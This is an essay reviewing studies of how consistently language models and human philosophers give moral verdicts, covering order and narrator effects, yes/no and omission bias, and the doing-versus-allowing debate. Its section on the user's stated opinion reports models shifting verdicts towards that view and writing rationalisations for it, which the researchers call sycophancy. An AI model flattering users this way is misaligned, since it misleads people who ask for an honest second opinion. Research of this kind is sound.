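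Changing the instructions while leaving the story untouched had larger effects. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices matter more than any of their changes to the stories, but they tested these choices on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. Rewriting the story flipped 8.9% of them, compared with 54.0% of the verdicts that blamed no one. The sample therefore contained a much larger share of easily flipped verdicts, so the 22.5% cannot be compared directly with the 7.5%.

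Few relevance judgments are safer than the judgment that the position of the instructions doesn't matter. Asking for the explanation first is different, because a model that writes out its reasons before it decides can use them. If its verdict changes, the one it gives after explaining may just be better considered.

### The order of the reasons

Tennant and colleagues ran the largest test of order. They claim to be "values-agnostic", but this applies only to the verdicts. They chose 200 short dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for an action and one against. In one, the user has to buy a large amount of supplies for a charity event on a small budget, and the only affordable goods were made in sweatshops.

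The researchers then varied the conversation in four ways:

- The reason for the action came either before or after the reason against it.
- The user gave both reasons in one message or spread them over two.
- The user said nothing about his own view, or said that he thought he should do it, or that he thought he should not.
- Later in the conversation the user added nothing, an irrelevant remark or a relevant new fact. The last two also came in versions typed in capital letters.

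That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations for each dilemma. With 200 dilemmas and four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro), the total is 48,000. Every conversation ended with the user asking what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time on a sample of 200 answers.

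Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice on whether to take the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. An unknown share of these reversals is due to chance. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, but commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers could not afford more repetitions. But chance cannot explain why all four models, on average, gave more weight to whichever reason came last.

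Order may be relevant, because speakers use it for emphasis. "He drinks, but he's a wonderful father" and "He's a wonderful father, but he drinks" state the same two facts but suggest different conclusions. A listener who gives more weight to the second half has understood the speaker correctly.

Testers can fairly reply that the order may show what the speaker cares about, but mentioning the sweatshop workers first doesn't make them any better off. Besides, a listener would look for this kind of emphasis within a single message, where Tennant and colleagues found no significant average effect of order in any of the four models. The last reason gained weight only when the user gave the two reasons in separate messages.

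Presenting the considerations in separate messages raises another doubt. In one of the dilemmas, a guest at a tropical resort has discovered "certain facts" about the management and asks whether to expose its unethical practices. In one ordering, the first message adds only that the guest could go on enjoying the vacation. Claude replies with advice, and the guest then mentions that the managers exploit local people and destroy the environment. A new reason given after the advice can look like an objection to it, or like a hint about which answer the user wants. Tennant and her co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that a user might bring up later considerations to persuade the model. The two orderings also contain different first replies from the model, so they differ in more than order.

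The testers can reply that the model has both reasons by the final question, and that an adviser who spoke too soon ought to reconsider from the beginning. That seems right as a standard for good advice, but a flip could still have two causes. The model may reasonably be treating the latest message as an objection that deserves an answer, or it may be giving too much weight to whatever it read last. A tester could distinguish these causes by having the user say at the start that two considerations will follow, in no particular order.

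By contrast, almost nobody would argue that irrelevant remarks should change a model's advice. In one conversation, the user breaks off to ask whether the model has noticed the gorgeous weather. All four models passed this test, since such remarks moved each model's average advice by less than 0.03 on the two-point scale. Capital letters made no difference either.

The models would also have passed if they had never changed their advice, so the researchers added the relevant facts. A language model invented each one as a new constraint meant to count against the advice given so far. In the everyday dilemmas, the models moved by up to 0.66 in the direction of the new fact. Claude moved least, by up to 0.4, and in the dilemmas about AI agents it moved by only 0.15 on average when the new fact favoured the action.

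In the resort conversation, the guest now adds that armed guards search everyone's luggage and devices, that the ferry leaves in two hours, and that it would surely be best to drop the idea. Claude tells the guest to stay safe, memorise the details and report the managers from home. This is sensible, because the guards affect when and how to expose the managers much more than whether to do it. Tennant and colleagues quote part of this reply as an example of Claude's resistance and suggest that the model may have suspected a test. A new fact can be relevant without being a reason to reverse the verdict, so the control also needs a judgment about relevance.

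### Order effects in philosophers

Philosophers also change their verdicts with the order of presentation, even when they specialise in the subject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), which tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

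The cases included two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Of those who read Push first, 45% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 24% of those who read Switch first. This was mostly because people judged Switch more harshly after reading Push.

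The order effect was no smaller among the philosophers, among those who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or when the researchers made people wait fifteen seconds and asked them to consider other versions of the case. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the acts equally (counting pairs in which a trapdoor replaced the push) rose from 26% to 56%, although that group was small. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

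Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between a safe programme that saves 200 and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among the philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% took it when they were described by how many would die.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to make a relevance judgment too. They call a factor biasing if, as they assume, philosophers "would not endorse as legitimate upon reflection" its influence on their judgments. This standard is attractive because it uses what the judges consider relevant rather than what the testers do, but the researchers still had to guess what the judges would consider relevant. They also consider the objection that someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," which makes the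 safe programme sound better, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600," which makes it sound worse. On that reading, the preferences would be rational. But the wording should then have had the same effect whether a scenario came first or second, and it didn't, since the second answer drifted towards the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open the possibility of some other rational explanation.

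The trolley result could reflect learning rather than a mistake. Someone who has just read about the hiker may notice for the first time that pulling the switch also kills a man, and so judge it more severely. This explanation is less plausible for specialists, who have known both cases for years.

These numbers are hard to compare with the ones for AI models. Tennant's group gave each model the same dilemma in both orders and counted every flip, including those due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared two groups of people, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The 21-point gap between 24% and 45% means that at least a fifth of the participants, and perhaps many more, would have treated the pair differently in the other order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. Its experiments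 presented every pair of situations in both orders, which is standard practice.

Order is not a good reason to change a verdict. But if ethics professors also change their verdicts with order, a model that flips on a fifth of its pairs may still be a fairly competent judge of moral questions, unless the professors are not competent judges either.

### Who tells the story

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the rewrites that they call point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than surface edits.

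| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Noise cannot explain the flips in the last column, and the change of narrator can explain only a minority of them. The column combines two rewrites. One turns the post into a story about "the main person," and it flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other keeps the first person but removes the forum's language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" That rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts. If removing the forum's language has a similar effect in the third-person version, the change of narrator adds only about six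 points.

The question did change in the first-person version. A driver who backs into his neighbour's gate and apologises at once is at fault but not an asshole, while a woman who enforces every clause of a contract against a grieving friend may be an asshole without being at fault for anything. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could reply that the forum uses the word as shorthand for having acted wrongly, and that most flips were more than slight changes in the degree of blame, since 58% of them, across all the rewrites, moved the narrator from blamed to not blamed or the reverse. Even so, a model trained on a great deal of Reddit may have learned, correctly, that the forum's question has its own standards.

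Rewriting a post in the third person may change how much a reader should trust it. When a man writes that his girlfriend overreacted, the reader has only his word for it, and he has an interest in the matter. A careful judge might discount his claim but accept it from an anonymous narrator, because it then sounds like an established fact. The models seem sensitive to a narrator's credibility. One post came from a man who had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey. None of the four models blamed him at first, but three did when a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

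But discounting doesn't fit the overall pattern very well. If the models were discounting first-person accounts, the third-person versions should have shifted blame from the narrator to the other party. Instead, verdicts blaming only one party became rarer, and verdicts blaming both or neither became more common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva still concede that such rewrites can change how much agency, intention or social distance a story conveys, and that these can be morally relevant.

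A deeper doubt comes from moral theories that give the agent's own standpoint special weight. On such theories a mother may care more about her daughter, or about a promise she has made, than an impartial observer would. Changing "she" to "I" still shouldn't change the verdict, because the permission belongs to the agent, whoever describes her. If Ann may save her own daughter first, then "Ann saved her daughter first" and "I saved my daughter first," said by Ann, deserve the same verdict. This holds even if right and wrong depend on who is judging, because the same model judges both versions. The tone may properly change, since one would put some things more gently to Ann than to someone else. The testers can therefore answer the theoretical objection fairly completely, but how well they can answer the objection about evidence depends on how carefully they write each pair.

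People also find it difficult to keep their moral judgments consistent when the narrator changes. In 2013, Tobia et al. examined whether philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. The philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction.

### What the user already thinks

The relevance judgment is least secure when the tester varies the user's own moral opinion. To test this, Tennant and colleagues fixed the model's first reply as a question about what the user thought he should do. The user then replied that he thought he should, or should not, take the action in question. GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the stated view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, though the shift could be as large as 1.5 points on single dilemmas.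 Claude showed no significant shift.

The researchers call this *moral deliberative sycophancy* because, in their view, the models adapt both their arguments and their verdicts to please the user. But there are two respectable reasons why an adviser might change its verdict a little. One is that a sincere moral opinion is evidence. The model has read a few sentences about the charity event, while the user knows the charity, the shop and the people who are coming. Many philosophers think you should become less sure of your own view when a well-informed person disagrees with you. On this account, an adviser that never changed its verdict would be making a mistake. The shift here is also small: 0.13 points, or about half of the smallest step on the rating scale.

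The other reason is that the decision is the user's to make. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people can disagree. If buying the goods and not buying them are both acceptable, the user's leaning towards one is a good reason to recommend it, as it would be if he were choosing between two careers.

In reply, the testers can point out that the user in the sweatshop conversation asks for a second opinion. He gives his view and adds, "But what do you think?" An answer that copies his view is of no use to him. Tennant and her co-authors also argue that an adviser should offer the best arguments available and not invent arguments for a conclusion the user already prefers. An adviser who defers to the user's right to decide can say so openly. To see whether the models did something less honest, the researchers had a language model search the replies for rationalising language. It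 flagged a reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro explaining why the constraints "absolve" the user of "sweatshop guilt." Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, and the models that shifted most used more of it. It also appeared when he hadn't stated one, so some of it reflects a general tendency of these models.

This is a strong reply, but it relies on reading the models' reasons, and a like-cases test was attractive because it would make that unnecessary. A changed verdict alone doesn't show whether an adviser is flattering someone or listening to them.

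### Whether steady models are better judges

When we can safely judge that two cases are alike in the relevant ways, a model's consistency between them might be evidence of its general competence. Caspar Oesterheld tested this in a small experiment described on the forum LessWrong. His reasoning, which resembles the case for like-cases tests, was that people who disagree about a philosophical question can often agree that two ways of asking it should get the same answer. He started with a dataset of critiques of arguments, which a model has to rate for quality. He had models reword them slightly and approved each of the 398 rewrites himself.

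His measure of inconsistency compares a model's average rating *X* of a critique with its average rating *Y* of the reworded version:

inconsistency = average of (*X* − *Y*)² ÷ variance of the model's ratings across the dataset

He corrected the numerator for random variation by collecting 20 to 40 ratings of each version. The division prevents a model from looking consistent by giving everything the same mark, which would earn a perfect score in a simple like-cases test. He measured competence by counting how often a model ranked critiques in the wrong order.

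Across 32 models, the more consistent ones ranked somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.38. This excludes one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent.

Oesterheld was more interested in whether making a given model more consistent also makes it better. He tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 sets of instructions and found a correlation of 0.24 between consistency and competence. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in competence. With an older model, Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Both experiments concern philosophical criticism in general, and the results might differ for moral verdicts.

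*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports a more direct attempt, in which the experimenters trained a model to give steady moral verdicts. The results were not encouraging. The model became more decisive, but when given two versions of a quarrel, one told by each party, it sided with the narrator in both 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more willing to accept the user's framing of a problem, doing so in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

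## Acting versus allowing

Testers can change a story's events as well as its wording or narrator. In one version a person causes a harm, and in the other she lets it happen. People often judge the person who lets it happen less harshly, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, replicated a classic 1991 experiment on it with 313 people. Many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so they don't consider the harsher judgment a mistake, as the word "bias" implies. A tester who expects the same verdict on both versions is therefore taking a side in a long dispute.

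### Four studies of models and people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in four studies. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, which set good consequences against a moral rule and included questions about assisted suicide and whistleblowing. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and more often than the people did. Dolan (2025),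 in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, adds that this happened whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

In Study 2 (474 participants) of the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models still favoured inaction. Most of them, with the exception of GPT-4o, also favoured the answer "no," so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed, even though the physical action stayed the same. People's answers changed much less.

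Study 3 gave 491 people and the four models everyday problems from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum also used in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments. Both tendencies appeared again. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" on these problems averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

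404 Media also reports figures on inaction, from questions about helping others. In one question, somebody who hates a job that helps a lot of people has to decide whether to quit. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, as when the person only has to stay in the job.

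These models often chose the altruistic option when that required action, which a model that always did nothing would never do. It looks more as if they tended both to be altruistic and to do nothing, and these tendencies conflicted in the version where altruism required action and reinforced each other in the other version.

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. One was trained only to predict text, one was further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed both tendencies strongly. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the tendencies probably come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a product. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one family of models and does not identify which part of the training is responsible.

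### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Testers can easily confuse a habit of saying "no" with a preference for doing nothing. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Suppose instead that the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with her. In each situation, a tester can ask about either option, and three imaginary respondents would answer as follows.

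| Situation | Question | Always says "no" | Prefers inaction | Always helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help her? | no | no | yes |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | no | yes | no |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the call? | no | no | no |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with her? | no | yes | yes |

The respondent who always says "no" contradicts himself, because he says he will neither leave the call nor stay on it. The respondent who prefers inaction stays on the call in one situation and with his roommate in the other. This is odd if only the roommate's problem matters, but he can act on both answers. A tester who asks only whether he would leave the call in the first situation and go to it in the second hears "no" twice from either respondent, and can't tell them apart.

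*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 218 pairs of cases that contrast acting with allowing. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put the deer down is waiting for the driver's decision, and the model has to say whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model has to say whether the driver will stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second, and the researchers count this as omission bias.

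Across 13 models, the share of such pairs ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17.9%. But "no" means inaction in every question Lee and colleagues ask, so some of these pairs may reflect only a tendency to answer "no".

There is some evidence that models prefer to answer "no." *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a slightly earlier generation of models on questions that offered either the neutral options A and B or "yes" and "no." In English, offering "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

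In a small study, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the trolley problem and let them choose between pushing a man, flipping the switch and doing nothing. Both models flipped the switch. One dilemma is very little evidence, but it suggests that a preference for inaction doesn't always determine a model's choice.

Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the parts of an answer more thoroughly. A model that answers "no" has picked a word, an option printed in a particular place, and a verdict. Huang varied these independently, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials, and asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean a bias towards "no," Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored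 −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the printed position for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no," Huang found no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. With reasoning switched on, Claude's score moved most of the way to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna behaved differently, scoring only −0.08 without reasoning, close enough to zero to be chance. But with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing. So the pull towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is not a fixed trait of language models, and correcting every model for it would make some of them worse.

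### When "no" twice is consistent

If a tester asks about doing something and then about not doing it, whether two "no" answers contradict each other depends on the question. A person must either leave or stay, so answering "no" to both "Will you leave?" and "Will you stay?" is a contradiction. But someone can consistently answer "no" to both "Is it wrong to leave?" and "Is it wrong to stay?", because both choices can be permissible.

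This affects Study 3, whose questions, according to 404 Media, took the form "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" (AITA stands for "Am I the asshole"). If a woman may either spend the evening with her partner or see her friends, she is not an asshole in either case, so a model can answer "no" to both questions without contradicting itself. People's answers to these problems showed a gap of only 4.6 points, so the models do differ from people, but that difference does not show that the models are inconsistent.

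Huang's questions are open to a similar doubt, since someone who is torn may neither approve nor oppose. Huang intended approving and opposing to be complements, and assumed that a model with no preference would answer at random. But the pull was strongest on dilemmas where the model rated the two options similarly, and it weakened where the model clearly favoured one.

But the models' answers were seldom as ambivalent as that suggests. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, 97.5% of answers gave a clear decision, and the decisions agreed well with the models' ratings (a typical correlation was 0.87). The instructions did ask for a decision, which must have reduced the number of noncommittal answers. Even so, a model that usually expresses a preference in free text ought to be able to express it with a "yes" or a "no." Ambivalence also can't explain why the order of the options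 matters.

So when a tester asks what someone will do, and the two questions cover all the options, the yes–no bias is a mistake on any moral theory. To show this, the tester needs only the premise that the options stay the same whichever one the question names. But the respondent in the table who prefers inaction never contradicts himself. To call his answers mistaken, we need a reason to think he should have treated the two situations alike.

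### What Cheung and colleagues claim

Cheung and colleagues mostly compare the models' preference for inaction with people's, rather than calling it an error. In their abstract, they describe the models' omission bias as stronger than the participants' and warn that relying on the models could "amplify human biases," but they do not argue that acting would have been right. Maier told Dolan the biases were "potentially problematic."

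But comparison with people can't be the whole standard. The models were also more altruistic than people, and the abstract does not call that a bias. If the models amplify a human bias, people already have that bias, so their answers can't be correct either. The paper also warns that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI," according to 404 Media. These points make more sense if acting and allowing are morally equal and both people and models wrongly treat them as different.

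On a more modest reading, "omission bias" means only a tendency towards inaction and doesn't imply a fault, just as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is biased but not at fault. Cheung and colleagues did measure such a tendency, and their finding holds whatever the right moral theory is. But on this reading the finding gives no reason to remove the tendency, just as the finding on altruism gives no reason to make models more selfish.

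### Smith, Jones and the drowned cousins

The best-known argument that acting and allowing are morally equal is itself a like-cases test. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked an American Medical Association policy that condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. He asked readers to compare two men. Smith stands to inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary.

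Rachels insisted that the cases be exactly alike except that one man kills and the other lets die, because otherwise another difference might explain our verdicts. He then argued that neither man behaved better. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could partly defend himself by saying that he only stood there, but nobody would accept that. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. He suggested that people think it does because the killings they hear about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting die mostly involve humane doctors. His companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death*, applies the same view to people who let strangers starve.

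One can agree with Rachels about Smith and Jones and still resist his conclusion. Jones was prepared to commit murder, so he is as bad a man as Smith, and part of Rachels's case concerns what we would infer about their characters. That doesn't settle whether their acts were equally wrong. Both acts are also so appalling that a modest difference between them would be hard to notice.

Defenders of the distinction also use pairs of cases. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, traces the modern debate to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought of a harm as the result of a sequence of events. Roughly, someone who starts the sequence or keeps it going does harm, and someone who fails to stop it allows harm. Foot later imagined a driver hurrying to save five people. If he hears of one other person who needs rescuing elsewhere, he may drive on and let that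 person die. If the one person is trapped on the road ahead, he may not run that person over to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both versions, yet most people judge them very differently.

Warren Quinn explained the difference by arguing that if others were allowed to harm you whenever it would do more good overall, you would have no say over what happened to your body and life, so they would not really be yours. You don't lose that say when somebody merely fails to help you. Kamm looks at what the victim loses. A person you let die loses only the life he would have had with your help, while a person you kill loses a life that did not depend on you.

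*Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses a related case. We might think a bystander may stop Maria from running over Wilfred, but may not force her to help Wilfred if he is already in trouble. The essay's title expresses a good objection. Wilfred has as much to lose either way, and might reasonably ask why it should matter so much how he comes to lose it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, press this objection. In Jonathan Bennett's plain description of the distinction, someone does harm if most of the ways she could have moved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not. It is hard to see why the number of such ways should make the difference between murder and a lesser wrong. Norcross (2008) begins his critique of Kamm by examining how much weight she puts on judgments about particular cases. If those judgments come from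 experience with ordinary murderers and bystanders, they may mislead us about unusual cases in which everything else is equal.

The defenders also disagree about how to distinguish doing from allowing, and the difference often isn't whether someone moves. Quinn described a rescuer on a driverless train who sees a man trapped on the track ahead but doesn't brake, because she wants to reach five other people in time. She has not moved, but Quinn thought she was responsible for the man's death in much the same way as a driver who runs him over. A doctor who switches off her patient's ventilator has moved, but many philosophers say that she lets him die, while a greedy nephew who flips the same switch kills him. A tester who codes "no" as allowing and "yes" as doing will misclassify some of these cases.

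### What one pair can prove

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called reasoning like Rachels's a *contrast argument*. He attacked its generalization from one pair of cases to all the others, although he is himself a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing.

Let *W*(*d*, *m*) be how wrong an act is. The letter *d* is 1 if the agent causes the harm and 0 if he lets it happen, and *m* stands for everything else, such as his motives. If Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, then *W*(1, *m*) = *W*(0, *m*) for one particular *m*, which includes a greedy cousin and a bath. To extend this to every other *m*, Rachels needs something like the following:

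*W*(*d*, *m*) = *f*(*d*) + *g*(*m*)

Kagan called the idea that wrongness adds up like this the additive assumption. If it holds, the difference between doing and allowing is always *f*(1) − *f*(0), whatever *m* is, so a difference of zero in the bathroom means a difference of zero in the hospital. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan pointed out that someone may find an equally good pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If both contrast arguments were valid, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die. He also asked why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied.

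The argument fails if, for example, an act is as wrong as the worst thing about it. If greed scores 10 points and killing 6, Smith and Jones both score 10 because both are greedy. Foot's driver isn't acting from greed, so he scores 6 if he runs over the trapped man and 0 if he leaves someone to die elsewhere. Killing matters under this rule, but Rachels's pair doesn't show it because Smith's greed outscores his killing.

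Values often combine in ways like this. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use apart. Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons in general behave this way. On this view, called *holism about reasons*, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

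Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Some people whose lives are worth living but less good are added, elsewhere, to a population of very well-off people. Parfit said that the resulting inequality is a bad feature, yet does not make the outcome worse than before. If that is coherent, comparing the two populations will make inequality look harmless even to someone who rightly thinks it bad. In the eight-case example, also, naming the victim changed Model B's verdict in only one of the four pairs.

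Defenders of contrast arguments can partly answer this by pointing out that addition isn't essential. If we multiply *f*(*d*) by *g*(*m*), and *g* is never zero, then a difference that vanishes in one case still vanishes in all of them. The argument fails only where the other features can change whether the difference matters at all, and a critic should give some reason to think that they do. The philosopher H. M. Malm defended the strategy in an article devoted to it, but also observed in *Between the Horns of the Negative-Positive Duty Debate* that both views of the distinction have seemingly persuasive examples and face equally persuasive counterexamples.

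In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill notes that Rachels's cases, and later ones by Kopeikin, make killing seem morally no different from letting die, while Hill's own cases make it seem worse. He infers that at least one of these intuitions must be mistaken, and each side has a theory about how the other went wrong. On Kagan's view, neither has to be mistaken, because the difference between killing and letting die could matter in Hill's cases but not in Rachels's.

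This is less damaging to a single test pair than to a large collection of them. A tester who writes one pair only has to show that the difference between acting and allowing is irrelevant in that pair, not everywhere. Many people would grant this for Rachels's case of Smith and Jones. But a consistency score over 218 pairs requires the same judgment about each pair, and Rachels's case supports it for only one.

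### The premise inside OMIT

Lee and colleagues tried to take disagreement among moral theories into account. They had a language model answer 657 pairs of questions in five roles: utilitarian, Kantian, Aristotelian, ethicist of care and contractualist (who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject). They kept the 218 pairs on which at least one role favoured one outcome in both versions and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome. The eight models in the main experiment answered "no" twice on 30% of these pairs, compared with 12% of a random sample of the excluded pairs.

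Lee and colleagues did not count a role as a party to the disagreement if it answered "no" to both versions. They reason that anyone who applies a philosophy consistently will favour the same outcome both times. This is true of utilitarians, but not of a Kantian who thinks that he must not kill but need not prevent every death. Their Kantian role is therefore counted only when its answers disregard the distinction between doing and allowing.

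A pair of trolley cases on the same pattern shows the effect. In the first, the trolley is heading for five people, and you could turn it onto a track with one. Some people say you shouldn't, because you would be killing the one. In the second, the trolley is heading for the one, and you could turn it onto the five. Everybody says you shouldn't. Someone who opposes turning the trolley in the first case has then answered "no" twice, letting five die in the first case and one in the second, so the scoring rule records omission bias. A utilitarian answers "yes" and then "no," and passes.

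Even a utilitarian should sometimes accept "no" as the answer to both questions in a pair. Malm described "simple conflicts", in which the choice is between killing one person and letting one other die. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Ann and you could deflect it onto Ben. Most people would leave it alone, and they would do the same if it were rolling towards Ben and could be deflected onto Ann. The outcomes are equally bad, so a utilitarian can accept both answers. The pairs in OMIT come from a set of deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, in which a model may well rate the two outcomes as about equal and leave things as they are.

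Reversing the default can also change other things. The instructions for writing the pairs forbid making the agent's boss the one who is about to act, because a model might then say "no" out of deference. This is a sensible relevance judgment, but the same instructions allow a hospital ethics committee or a court in that role. A nurse who would not start a procedure herself may have good reason not to obstruct a committee that has approved it, even if she has no bias toward inaction.

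Other pairs provide much stronger evidence against the models. In one, you have promised to repay a relative who no longer needs the money. You decide whether to start the repayment in one version, and whether to cancel a transfer you have already scheduled in the other. Someone who answers "no" both times breaks or keeps the promise depending on whether he had already scheduled the transfer. The distinction between doing and allowing harm hardly justifies this. It doesn't obviously justify the 99.25% either, since quitting a job that helps people looks more like withdrawing help than like attacking someone. So even if the distinction is sound, it excuses only part of the models' preference for inaction, and neither test measures how large that part is.

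Lee and colleagues write that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally superior. That is correct, because they count answering "yes" twice as a bias, just as they do answering "no" twice. But their test is not neutral between moral theories. It requires the model to rank the outcomes the same way regardless of who or what brings them about, and many moral theories reject that requirement.

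### Whether correcting a bias takes sides

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the effort to rid models of such tendencies. They argue that correcting a bias presupposes a normative choice about what the corrected answer should be, so removing a model's biases does not make it neutral. They imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car with a bias towards inaction keeps going, but neither staying on course nor turning is a neutral option.

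The argument applies well to the preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of reducing it. When they told eight models to think step by step before answering, the average share of pairs answered "no" both times fell from 30% to 14%. The share answered "yes" both times rose from 6% to 14%, and the share in which the model favoured one outcome throughout rose from 64% to 72%. Calling this an improvement assumes that the model should favour one outcome throughout. A defender of Foot's distinction would want to look at the pairs before agreeing, because some of the models may have stopped respecting the distinction.

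Dentella and colleagues say that their reasoning also applies to biases found only in language models, including the yes–no bias. This is less convincing, because a developer can avoid the yes–no bias without choosing the model's answer for it. Consistency alone does not favour either side. If a model says that it will neither leave the call nor stay on it, teaching it either answer would make it consistent, and choosing between them would be a moral decision. But the developer can instead ask the model to describe in its own words what it would do, as Huang did, have a second model classify the reply, and keep the first model's verdict, whether it favours the call or the roommate. Two such classifiers, from different companies, agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned a reply to opposite sides.

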